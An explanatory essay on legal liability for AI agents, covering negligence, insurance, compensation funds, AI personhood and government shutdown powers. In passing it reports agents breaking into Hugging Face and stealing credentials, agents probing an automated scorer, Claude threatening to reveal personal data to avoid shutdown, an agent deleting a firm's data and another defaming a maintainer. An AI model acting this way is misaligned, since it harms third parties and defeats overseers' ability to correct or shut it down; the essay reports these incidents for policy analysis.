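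Brinsa's approach works much better for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models, written their task and run the test, so it could not blame a customer. It had also let the run continue despite warnings. Hugging Face would have a strong negligence claim, although it might have to argue that stolen code and credentials count as more than financial loss. Model developers therefore face a much greater risk of liability when they run their own agents than when they sell models to others.

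Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that AI largely fits traditional tort law. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises his exceptions as complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. These exceptions are large for AI agents, because an agent that combines one company's model with another's tools and a third's cloud service is highly complex.

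There is a reasonable case against making developers pay more readily. An article in Lawfare argues that society may gain more from improving AI than developers and users do, so overly strict liability could delay useful products. But developers don't bear all the costs either. If PocketOS and its customers absorb the loss, Anthropic has less financial reason to train the next model to ask before deleting anything.

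A negligence rule may also discourage developers from looking for problems, since finding a dangerous tendency in a model creates evidence that the developer could foresee the harm. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern advanced AI, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks, and wants independent experts to check developers' work beforehand. Strict liability would partly remove the disincentive to look, since developers would gain less by staying ignorant.

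In some cases nobody would have to pay. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is most plausible when the user, the toolmaker and the developer all took reasonable care and the agent still caused harm. Negligence law then leaves the loss with the victim, as it does after many ordinary accidents. Trahan's draft would make the developer pay even then.

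None of these rules helps much when the operator can't be identified. Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, could have considered an ordinary defamation claim, but the agent's operator stayed anonymous. He might have asked a court to order an internet company to name the operator. That would have taken time and money, and the operator might have turned out to be a hobbyist who couldn't afford to pay damages.

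## Could insurance or a compensation fund cover harm with no liable person?

Liability insurance can pay victims when the liable firm can't afford to, but it covers only what the policyholder legally owes, so it can't help when nobody can identify a liable person. A compensation fund can pay victims without first identifying a defendant.

Suppose an AI agent wipes a dental clinic's appointment records. If the agent belongs to a start-up with $3,000 in the bank, the clinic can win in court and still collect almost nothing. If the agent can be traced only to a rented server and a false name, the clinic has nobody to sue. Compulsory insurance would pay the clinic when the start-up can't, but only a compensation fund would help when nobody can be identified.

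### A firm that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what it owes. Friedman (2025) explains in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that when a firm is judgment-proof, victims aren't fully compensated and the firm has less reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it can pay.

Take a firm with $50 million in assets whose agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is

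0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is

0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million

It therefore faces a twentieth of the risk it creates. If the law makes it buy $300 million of cover, the policy answers for $3 million of the expected harm and leaves $7 million. (If victims can also take the firm's own $50 million, the remainder falls to $6.5 million.)

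The policy can also give the firm a reason to take precautions. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but an uninsured firm would save only $0.25 million and so wouldn't buy it. An insurer that priced the risk accurately would cut the premium by $1.5 million, making the safeguard worth buying.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and insurers would assess the models. Weil prefers this to licensed auditors whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer that is too lenient loses its own money. Each policy would cover the developer's activities as a whole, so cover wouldn't depend on what anyone intended a model to be used for. A major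 change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a fresh assessment.

Insurance still depends on liability rules. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian policy group that insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs unless the law makes them liable. If a developer would owe nothing for a case like the PocketOS deletion, its insurance would pay nothing either. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

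### What insurers are excluding and selling

A law can require cover only if somebody sells it, and many American insurers are preparing to stop covering AI-related damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank study, cites a report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for these exclusions in 2026.

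Many insurers use standard wording from the data company Verisk. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a form, dated January 2026, that excludes injury and property damage linked to generative AI from general liability coverage. The form defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code. Most current agents run on such models, so the exclusion probably already applies to harm they cause. Verisk confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

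W.R. Berkley's wording goes further and excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint. But insurers don't have to use an exclusion that has been approved. AIG says it has no current plans to use its own, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were still deciding how broad theirs would be.

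Older policies often don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in this "silent" cover, which nobody has priced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The paper comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures agents, and has co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some industry figures told the *Financial Times* that such warnings are overblown and help to sell new products. AIUC does sell such products, but the exclusion filings suggest that its competitors are worried too.

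Silent cover is also uncertain for the customer. The Insurance Business article *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts disputes in which a business blames the developer, the developer blames the business's settings, and it is unclear whose policy pays. Some cyber policies cover the acts of a "user". If that means an employee or contractor, an agent's unauthorised actions may not be covered.

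New AI policies offer limits of $2 million to $50 million, for premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. AIUC requires customers to meet its own safety standard for agents, with outside tests every quarter. Munich Re pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. This coverage suits a model with a measurable error rate much better than an agent that completes its task correctly but breaks into someone's server to do it. An add-on from AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but excludes users of third-party services, so it would probably not have helped PocketOS.

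The largest developers can't buy much insurance either. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, the same amount as in the example above. That would leave most of a $1 billion loss uninsured.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and few exist for AI. Known losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so underwriters have no useful average. Insurers also can't easily see which models a customer runs or how the customer controls them.

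Weil replies that insurers have priced new risks before, covering satellite launches before any satellite had been lost and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. An insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to sell coverage. It can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate, which gives the developer a reason to be open about them.

This is a good answer to the lack of data, but it doesn't deal with many losses that happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $13 million. If every customer runs the same model and one defect affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, so the insurer could calculate a fair premium,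 but it would also need to have $1 billion available at any time.

According to CSIS, insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. They may well be right about ordinary mistakes by agents, where different customers' losses are largely independent.

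### Harm above the policy limit

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private markets could absorb at most the low tens of billions of dollars from one catastrophe. It considers cover in the billions achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. For larger losses, it sketches a layered scheme like the one for US nuclear power. Companies would first carry about $500 million privately, then an industry-funded pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the federal government would cover losses beyond that. Because developers and insurers would pay before the public, they would have a reason to prevent losses.

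Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. In the example, $650 million remains after the firm's $50 million and its $300 million policy are used up. If three rivals had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they would pay $325 million, $195 million and $130 million. Friedman models this on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. The risk of having to pay should give developers a reason to watch one another and share safety tools.

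Investors could carry some of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which already exist for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity and receive high yearly payments from the developer, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% a year and would want four to six times that on top:

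2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

Five developers paying $10 million each could therefore support a pool of roughly $350 million to $500 million. That is small for a catastrophe, though the proposal treats it as a starting point.

No plan of this kind could cover a loss on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) suggests charging developers for such risks before they materialise, through punitive damages in cases that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each of the 100 would receive an equal share of that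 $2 billion, or $20 million, on top of the $100,000. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

The 0.2% is hard to estimate. If a jury in a case like the attack on Hugging Face put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.001%, the punitive award would be $10 million. At 0.1% it would be $1 billion, and nobody currently knows how to choose between those figures. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. Courts would also have to drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. The method would not help if the first serious failure were the catastrophe itself.

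### The European Parliament's two resolutions

All these plans need an identifiable responsible company. The European Parliament's resolution on robots (2017) went beyond this by asking the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for damage that no policy covers. Each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund, so that anyone dealing with it could see who contributed and what limits applied. Manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the fund might have their liability limited in return. The resolution also raised the idea of making robots legal persons. Insurance Europe, the industry's trade body, objected to the call for blanket compulsory insurance, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017).

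Three years later, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) set out a full draft regulation. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry liability insurance. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or certain other economic losses. Each cap applied to the combined claims of everyone harmed by the same operation of a system. If one operation of an agent caused €50,000 of property damage to each of 200 small firms, their losses would total €10 million, but under the cap each firm would receive €5,000.

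Compulsory insurance covered only systems on a list of high-risk technologies and sectors, so an unlisted office assistant would need no cover, whatever it did. The Parliament partly anticipated this by proposing strict liability for unlisted systems that had caused repeated serious incidents.

The 2020 text also gave funds a much smaller role. It rejected a publicly funded scheme at EU level and only encouraged member states to set up temporary funds in exceptional cases, such as mass harm far above the caps. If an outsider tampered with a system and couldn't be traced or couldn't pay, the operator would have to compensate the victim. That would help people harmed by a hijacked agent, but not those harmed by an agent whose operator has disappeared. Neither resolution became law.

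### Funds that pay when nobody can be found

Governments already run schemes for other harms where suing someone may not work.

| Scheme | Who pays in | What triggers payment | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor guarantee funds in the EU | Usually motor insurers, and so insured drivers | Harm by an uninsured or unidentified vehicle | Varies by country, but at least the legal minimum cover |
| US nuclear scheme | Reactor operators, through insurance and then a charge on every reactor | A nuclear accident | About $16 billion per accident |
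| International oil-spill fund | Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea | A tanker spill where the shipowner can't pay in full, isn't liable or is unknown | Just under $300 million per spill, with more in some countries |
| US vaccine-injury programme | Vaccine makers, through a tax on each dose | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused it | $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death; no cap on medical costs |

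The nuclear scheme is the least suited to cases where the operator is missing, though people propose it for AI most often. As CSIS points out, everyone knows where the reactors are, while thousands of businesses run AI models in places that no single regulator oversees. The vaccine programme suits harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care, because it pays without proof of fault. However, it still requires knowing which product the victim received.

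Motor and oil-spill funds can both pay when nobody knows who caused the harm. The oil fund's way of raising money would suit AI better, because motor funds depend on most drivers being insured, and most agents aren't. The oil fund charges a fairly small number of large companies according to how much oil they receive. An AI fund could charge model developers and cloud-computing companies according to how much agents use their services. It would collect nothing from someone running a free model on a home computer, just as motor funds collect nothing from uninsured drivers, but anyone harmed by that person's agent could still claim.

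The levy might be small. If a fund paid 2,000 claims a year averaging $15,000, it would need $30 million before running costs. Spread over $100 billion of industry revenue, that is 3 cents for every $100. (These figures are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them.)

A claim would be harder to prove than under either existing fund. A victim of an unidentified driver can usually show that a car was involved, and a claimant on the oil fund must show that the oil came from a ship. The dental clinic would have to show that an AI agent had deleted its records, but a human hacker or careless employee could have left similar traces. A fund might therefore require server logs and a police report.

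Fraud is a related worry. EU law lets countries exclude property damage by unidentified vehicles from compensation unless someone was also seriously hurt, because drivers can easily damage their own cars and blame a stranger. An AI fund that copied this exclusion would pay almost nothing, since agents have so far mostly damaged data and accounts. A low cap on payouts, combined with a deductible, would be a better protection against fraud. A fund limited to property damage and injury would still not have helped Scott Shambaugh, whose reputation was harmed.

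### Would firms take less care?

People who don't bear a loss have less reason to prevent it. Insurers can counter this by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more and making customers bear part of each loss, but they don't always do so. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on customers' security. Compulsory AI insurance could likewise pay victims without making agents much safer.

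Friedman's main answer is that, in his own scheme, rivals should pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. He adds that uninsured firms already take risks at other people's expense, so sharing the cost among developers at least moves it from the public to companies that can do something about the risk. A cap on liability is harder to defend, because under the limited liability the Parliament considered in 2017, a contributor would gain nothing financially by preventing harm above its limit. Weil objects to the nuclear scheme's cap for the same reason, though he supports its rule that every operator contributes after an accident.

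Levies also make careful firms pay for harm caused by careless ones. Friedman would scale each developer's share to its riskiness, but the proposed measures, such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, mostly reflect the developer's size. A large, careful developer could therefore pay more than a small, reckless one. In the example, a rival might owe $325 million for a disaster it could not have prevented. AI Frontiers suggests an index based on independent safety tests, which would be fairer if the tests could predict how agents behave outside testing.

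The unfairness seems tolerable for a small fund that covers harm from agents whose operators can't be traced. Careful drivers already pay a little for hit-and-run accidents, and developers profit from a market in which anyone can run an agent anonymously. The fund should also be able to reclaim its money from an operator who later comes forward, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, though anonymously. Otherwise, operators would have one more reason to stay hidden.

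## Would it help to make the AI itself a legal person?

A compensation fund would pay people harmed by agents whose operators can't be found. Some legal scholars propose letting victims sue the agent itself instead. This would help if the agent had money and the victim had nobody else to sue. In most other cases it could leave victims worse off, because the people behind an agent usually have more money than the agent and might use its separate legal status to avoid paying.

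### What a legal person can do

Legal personhood is the capacity to have legal rights and duties. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), most legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person: natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies. A company can own a building, sign a lease, sue its tenant and be sued, all in its own name, but it can't vote or marry.

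*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle whose parts lawmakers can grant separately. They have already done so for things that are neither people nor groups of people. In 2017, for example, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, drawing on Māori ideas about the obligations that come with relationships.

Most companies also have limited liability, which means a company's creditors can take its assets but normally not its shareholders' homes. Limited liability is a separate choice from legal personhood. A Scottish partnership is a legal person, but its partners must still pay any debts it can't.

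Personhood also differs from moral status, which concerns whether something matters for its own sake, for instance because it can suffer. A company is a legal person even though it can't suffer, and most countries don't treat dogs as legal persons even though they can. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". If AI systems turned out to be conscious, the case for protecting them from abuse would be stronger, but this wouldn't settle whether they should pay damages.

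### Europe's "electronic persons"

In its 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider insurance, funds and a new legal status. Under that status, the most sophisticated robots might "in the long run" become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution also states that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

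Even so, in April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics told the Commission in a letter that electronic personhood would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories (RENFORCE Blog, 2018).

The signatories argued that neither existing kind of personhood would suit a robot. If the law treated robots like human beings, they might acquire rights, which the signatories thought would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. If it treated them like companies, natural persons would have to represent and direct each robot, according to the letter as UP' Magazine quotes it.

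The first objection has little force against what Parliament described, because the law can impose a duty to pay for damage without granting human rights. The second is a good reason to require human owners or directors, but it doesn't rule out personhood for an AI system that has them.

The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when it adopted its resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution calls legal personality for AI systems "not necessary", because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Victims would claim against operators instead.

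European Law Blog's *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* replies that personality would increase liability, not reduce it. That is true only if the AI system is liable in addition to the operator, not instead of it. The question has mattered little in practice in the EU since then, because the AI Act places duties only on people and organisations.

### An agent with something to lose

The case for personhood is strongest when an agent has no operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical AI system designed to earn enough to pay for its own servers and run indefinitely. If it harms someone, the victim may have nobody to sue, even though the system has money. The paper draws an analogy to maritime law, under which authorities can arrest a ship and claimants can sue the ship itself.

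The comparison with a ship works for the agent's money but less well for the agent itself. A ship is valuable and can be in only one place. A copy of an agent may be worth almost nothing to a creditor, and seizing it may leave other copies running.

Personhood might also give agents a reason to obey the law. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced AI systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts, so that courts can hold them accountable, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). An agent needs money or computing power to pursue its goals, so the threat of losing either could influence it even if it isn't conscious and can't feel fear. A judge could also bar a lawbreaking agent from using computing power.

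Suppose an agent with $10,000 could gain $3,000 by breaking into a competitor's system, and a court would take all its original money if it were caught. With a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is

0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000

which is more than the gain, so an agent that cared only about money would leave the system alone. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is only $2,000 and the break-in pays. The second figure may be closer to reality, because neither of the victims Anthropic reached after its models' break-ins had noticed anything.

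Agents threatened with punishment may also try to escape it instead of obeying. OpenAI's agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. In Anthropic's simulated company, Claude threatened to reveal personal information after learning that managers planned to shut it down. An agent with property to protect might likewise hide it or pressure the person suing.

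Many current agents also work on one task for a few hours. A recruitment agent that has to fill a vacancy by the end of the month has little incentive to avoid a judgment two years later. A developer could train it to avoid future penalties, but one who could do that reliably could probably train it to obey the law directly. AI Frontiers accepts that nobody knows yet whether legal incentives would change how AI systems behave.

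The right to own property also carries risks. AI Frontiers warns that a powerful AI system could use property, contracts and control of companies to accumulate wealth and political power at everyone else's expense, though it might also do so without legal status. The danger would be greatest if personhood included the vote, since one company could create enormous numbers of voters by copying an agent. A status limited to being sued and paying damages would avoid the voting problem.

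### A $1 million loss and $10,000 in the bank

Suppose an AI agent runs a small data-cleaning business with $10,000 in its account. It corrupts a wholesaler's stock records, causing a $1 million loss. The person who set up the agent has another $400,000 and was careless enough to be liable for negligence.

If the agent isn't a legal person, the business's money belongs to the agent's operator, and the wholesaler can collect $410,000. If the agent is a legal person and its operator has limited liability, the wholesaler gets $10,000, which is 1% of its loss, and the operator keeps the $400,000.

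Lawmakers could require the agent to hold capital. If it held a reserve of $250,000 on top of its working money, the wholesaler would get $260,000. Covering the whole loss would take a reserve of $990,000. If tying up that money costs 8% a year, the business would have to pay $79,200 annually, which is far too much for a business this small. Compulsory insurance would be cheaper, because many businesses would share the risk. The agent would also have to keep the reserve for as long as it operated, because if it needed the money only at registration, it could spend it before causing any harm.

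| What the wholesaler can collect | Operator found and liable | Operator can't be found |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isn't a legal person | $410,000 | Probably nothing |
| The agent is a person and the operator has limited liability | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The same, with a $250,000 reserve | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| The agent is a person and the operator stays liable | $410,000 | $10,000 |

The harm in this example comes from limited liability, not personhood. If lawmakers made the agent a legal person but kept its operator liable, as Scottish partners are, the wholesaler would never be worse off than it is without personhood. But it would gain only if the operator had disappeared, and then only $10,000. The reserve looks better in that case, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to deposit $250,000 with a regulator.

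A large firm would have even more reason to exploit limited liability. It could make each of its 100 agents a separate legal person, collect the profits every month and leave $10,000 in each account. Firms can already do something similar with subsidiaries, and courts sometimes make owners pay if they abuse the arrangement. But subsidiaries usually have human directors, whom a court can ban or punish for fraud. There would be no such check on an agent without a director.

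### Which agent did it?

A court that wanted to punish an agent would first have to identify it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* that this is difficult because AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it could be to choose a defendant. If each agent that took part were a separate person, Hugging Face would have about 700 defendants, most of which stopped existing when OpenAI ended the test. If the underlying model were the defendant, a judgment could affect every customer using the model, including those whose agents had done nothing wrong. The group as a whole might be a better choice, but agents could join or leave it at any moment.

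Agents could also exploit whichever answer the court chose. An agent facing a $10,000 penalty could pass its task and memory to a new copy and let the original go bankrupt. Human debtors can hide money from creditors, but they can't escape a debt by continuing as a new legal person.

### Companies run by AI

One way around the counting problem is to make a company the legal person and let AI agents run it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a company, the "A-corp". It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would disclose their identities, and changes of ownership would go on a public record. Any number of AI agents could act through it, so a court could take the company's assets without first working out which agent caused the harm.

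The proposal assumes that agents need resources, above all computing power, and will hold them through A-corps. That is plausible for an agent that buys or sells things. In the earlier packaging example, the supplier could refuse to deal with a purchasing agent unless it had a company behind it, which the supplier could sue if a deal went wrong. The assumption is much less plausible for an agent that runs a free model on a home computer or steals what it needs. OpenAI's agents collected Hugging Face's cloud credentials without owning anything.

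Argentina's government has proposed going further, with a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would operate. As President Javier Milei described it in June 2026, the corporation could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. BusinessDay points out that the company would be the legal person, not the AI system running it.

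Milei called limited liability a precondition for such companies where AI systems exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments. Argentina's presidency defended the plan against criticism from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, arguing that legal personhood lets an organisation own assets and puts its legal relationships in one place. That is a fair account of personhood, but the more unpredictable the company's agents are, the more its victims need someone who can pay, and limited liability reduces what they can collect.

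In July, The Next Web (2026) noted that the bill's liability provisions might conflict with its promise of full autonomy. The government backed down in August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible human or legal entity, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The bill was still in a Senate committee on 20 August.

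The change rules out a company with nobody responsible for it, but it may leave a loophole. Bullrich said the administrative body would need at least one legal entity competent to control the automated systems. If another company can fill that role, that company could also have only $10,000 in the bank. Lawmakers could close the loophole by requiring a named human, or a company with enough capital or insurance to pay.

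### Duties without rights

Lawmakers could also give agents legal duties without giving them the right to own property or make contracts. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, discusses this as part of Law-Following AI, a proposal that developers should design agents to refuse to act illegally for the people they work for. But the law imposes duties on persons, and O'Keefe doesn't argue that agents should be legal persons. Telling an agent to follow the law therefore has little meaning unless lawmakers create duties that apply to agents.

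The legal scholars Gervais and Nay distinguish a system's legal status from attribution, which is how the law assigns intent and responsibility. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they think attribution "can operate without status". A court could consider what an agent did and hold its developer, deployer or user responsible without treating the agent as a person.

Giving agents duties could also remove the main obstacle to treating them like employees, which is that software has no legal duties to breach. If agents had a duty not to break into computers, the Australian gym could prove a breach, and a court could make the agent's user pay for the harm. The agent wouldn't need a bank account, and nobody would gain limited liability. This seems to be the most useful form of the idea, though lawmakers would still have to decide when the user should pay and when the developer should.

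Faroldi thinks general agents should treat legal norms as reasons for action and not merely as costs. A recruitment agent that treated discrimination law as a cost might mark down older applicants whenever the expected fine was smaller than the expected benefit. An agent that accepted the law as a reason wouldn't make that calculation. Faroldi writes that to train such an agent, developers would have to separate evaluative from technical information in the reward signal, so that the agent learned what it ought to do separately from what works.

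Faroldi compares agents with humans, whom the law addresses directly. Humans respond to reasons, behave too unpredictably for physical constraints to be enough, and have inner states that others can't reliably observe. He argues that sufficiently general agents meet all three conditions, but they meet the first only "if properly designed", which assumes that training has already worked. The evidence so far that agents respond to reasons is mixed. In Anthropic's re-runs of its incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 showed restraint when there were signs that an attack was unauthorised, but hints of real harm did little to restrain Mythos 5.

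Faroldi's third condition also makes his proposal hard to enforce. If observers can't tell whether an agent accepts a norm or only complies while watched, a regulator can't certify that it accepts the norm. He recommends internal audits of whether an agent's goals stay stable, and tests for harmful sequences of actions as well as harmful outputs. The tests could at least show how often an agent breaks the law under test conditions.

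An agent that ignores a legal duty can't go to prison and may have nothing to pay with, so people have to enforce the duty. A developer can retrain the model, a court can make a user pay, and other companies can refuse to deal with the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that an agent without a clear owner shouldn't be able to register. A registered agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its digital credential expired or it missed a required check-in, and every participating system would then reject it.

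Like the trusted registries that the six cybersecurity agencies recommend, this deals with ownerless agents more directly than a lawsuit would, and it doesn't require personhood. But it works only on systems that take part.

Developers can start training agents to obey the law before lawmakers settle any of this. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hires a team of AI agents instead of people, and points out that the agents will either comply with the law or violate it in practice, whatever their legal status. The harder problem for developers is that the law is often unclear. If MJ Rathbun had checked whether its blog post about Scott Shambaugh was lawful, it would have faced questions about defamation that courts can take months to answer.

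### Bans in American states

AI systems aren't legal persons under current US law, and four states have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. AI Frontiers counted similar bills in 12 states as of September.

Not all the early laws were mainly about AI. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains that Idaho's and Utah's statutes also cover animals, nature and inanimate objects, and were a reaction to campaigns to expand personhood. Cole Christensen, the sponsor of North Dakota's law, was more concerned with AI and told Bloomberg Law that lawmakers had to protect the rights of human beings (*US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023). Tennessee's law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person",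 according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

Some newer bills also address consciousness. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. AI Frontiers reports that recent bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin list things an AI system can't do, including marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but in September AI Frontiers didn't include Oklahoma among the states that had enacted bans.

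*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* found that the motives of people who support bills to ban AI personhood include religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable, and that many of the bills share nearly identical text. The sponsor of Ohio's bill, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

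California banned that defence without addressing personhood. A ban on personhood does have the further advantage of stopping judges from creating a new legal person that operators could use to avoid liability. The wholesaler example suggests that this risk is worth taking seriously. Declaring that AI can't be conscious is much harder to defend, because a legislature can't settle a scientific question by vote, and liability doesn't depend on the answer.

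These laws are ordinary statutes that a legislature can repeal, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that they close the question of personhood permanently. But AI Frontiers reasonably warns that laws can be hard to undo once they are in force.

AI Frontiers points out that the bans don't address whether AI agents can run a company, so an agent in Tennessee might be able to run one that humans own. Ohio's bill would make this harder by barring AI systems from holding corporate office.

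Giving AI agents duties without rights could be harder in these states. A Tennessee statute that forbids "a person" to break into a computer doesn't apply to an agent, so lawmakers would have to name agents expressly to give them that duty. If the Ohio bill passed, lawmakers there might first have to amend the rule that an AI system can't bear responsibility for harm.

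## Can a government stop an AI system that no operator controls?

A government can probably stop an ownerless AI agent if a company within its jurisdiction still supplies the agent's model, server or money. It is much less likely to succeed once the agent runs its own copy of a model on machines in several countries. Most of the available legal powers work through orders to a person or company, so success depends heavily on which people or companies are still involved with the agent. No government has had to try this yet, because in the best-documented incidents of 2026 somebody could have switched the agents off.

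### Orders to the provider

Many agents rely at each step on a model that runs on its developer's servers. The developer can stop such an agent by closing one account, without knowing where the rest of the agent's software is running. That may not be enough if the agent can use more than one model. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so every one of those companies would have had to act to stop the agent.

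In the EU, the European Commission deals with model developers. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it "may request providers" to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101. The Commission can also request safety measures if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before any request. This procedure is much better suited to resolving a dispute with a company than to stopping an agent that is already breaking into systems.

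Withdrawal and recall are also less effective for software than for physical products. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recalling it as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A developer that has published a model for public download can take the file off its website, but it can't disable the copies on other people's computers. A developer may also lose control of a model that isn't freely downloadable. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that licenses its model to a firm for private use. The firm turns it into a hacking agent on rented hardware, and the developer cannot switch it off.

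The US government has already taken two models offline through their developer, more or less by accident. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

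Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill that Roll Call describes, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power to order a company to stop running a model, cut off particular users or shut the model down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell its users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. A company that disobeyed could be penalized up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days.

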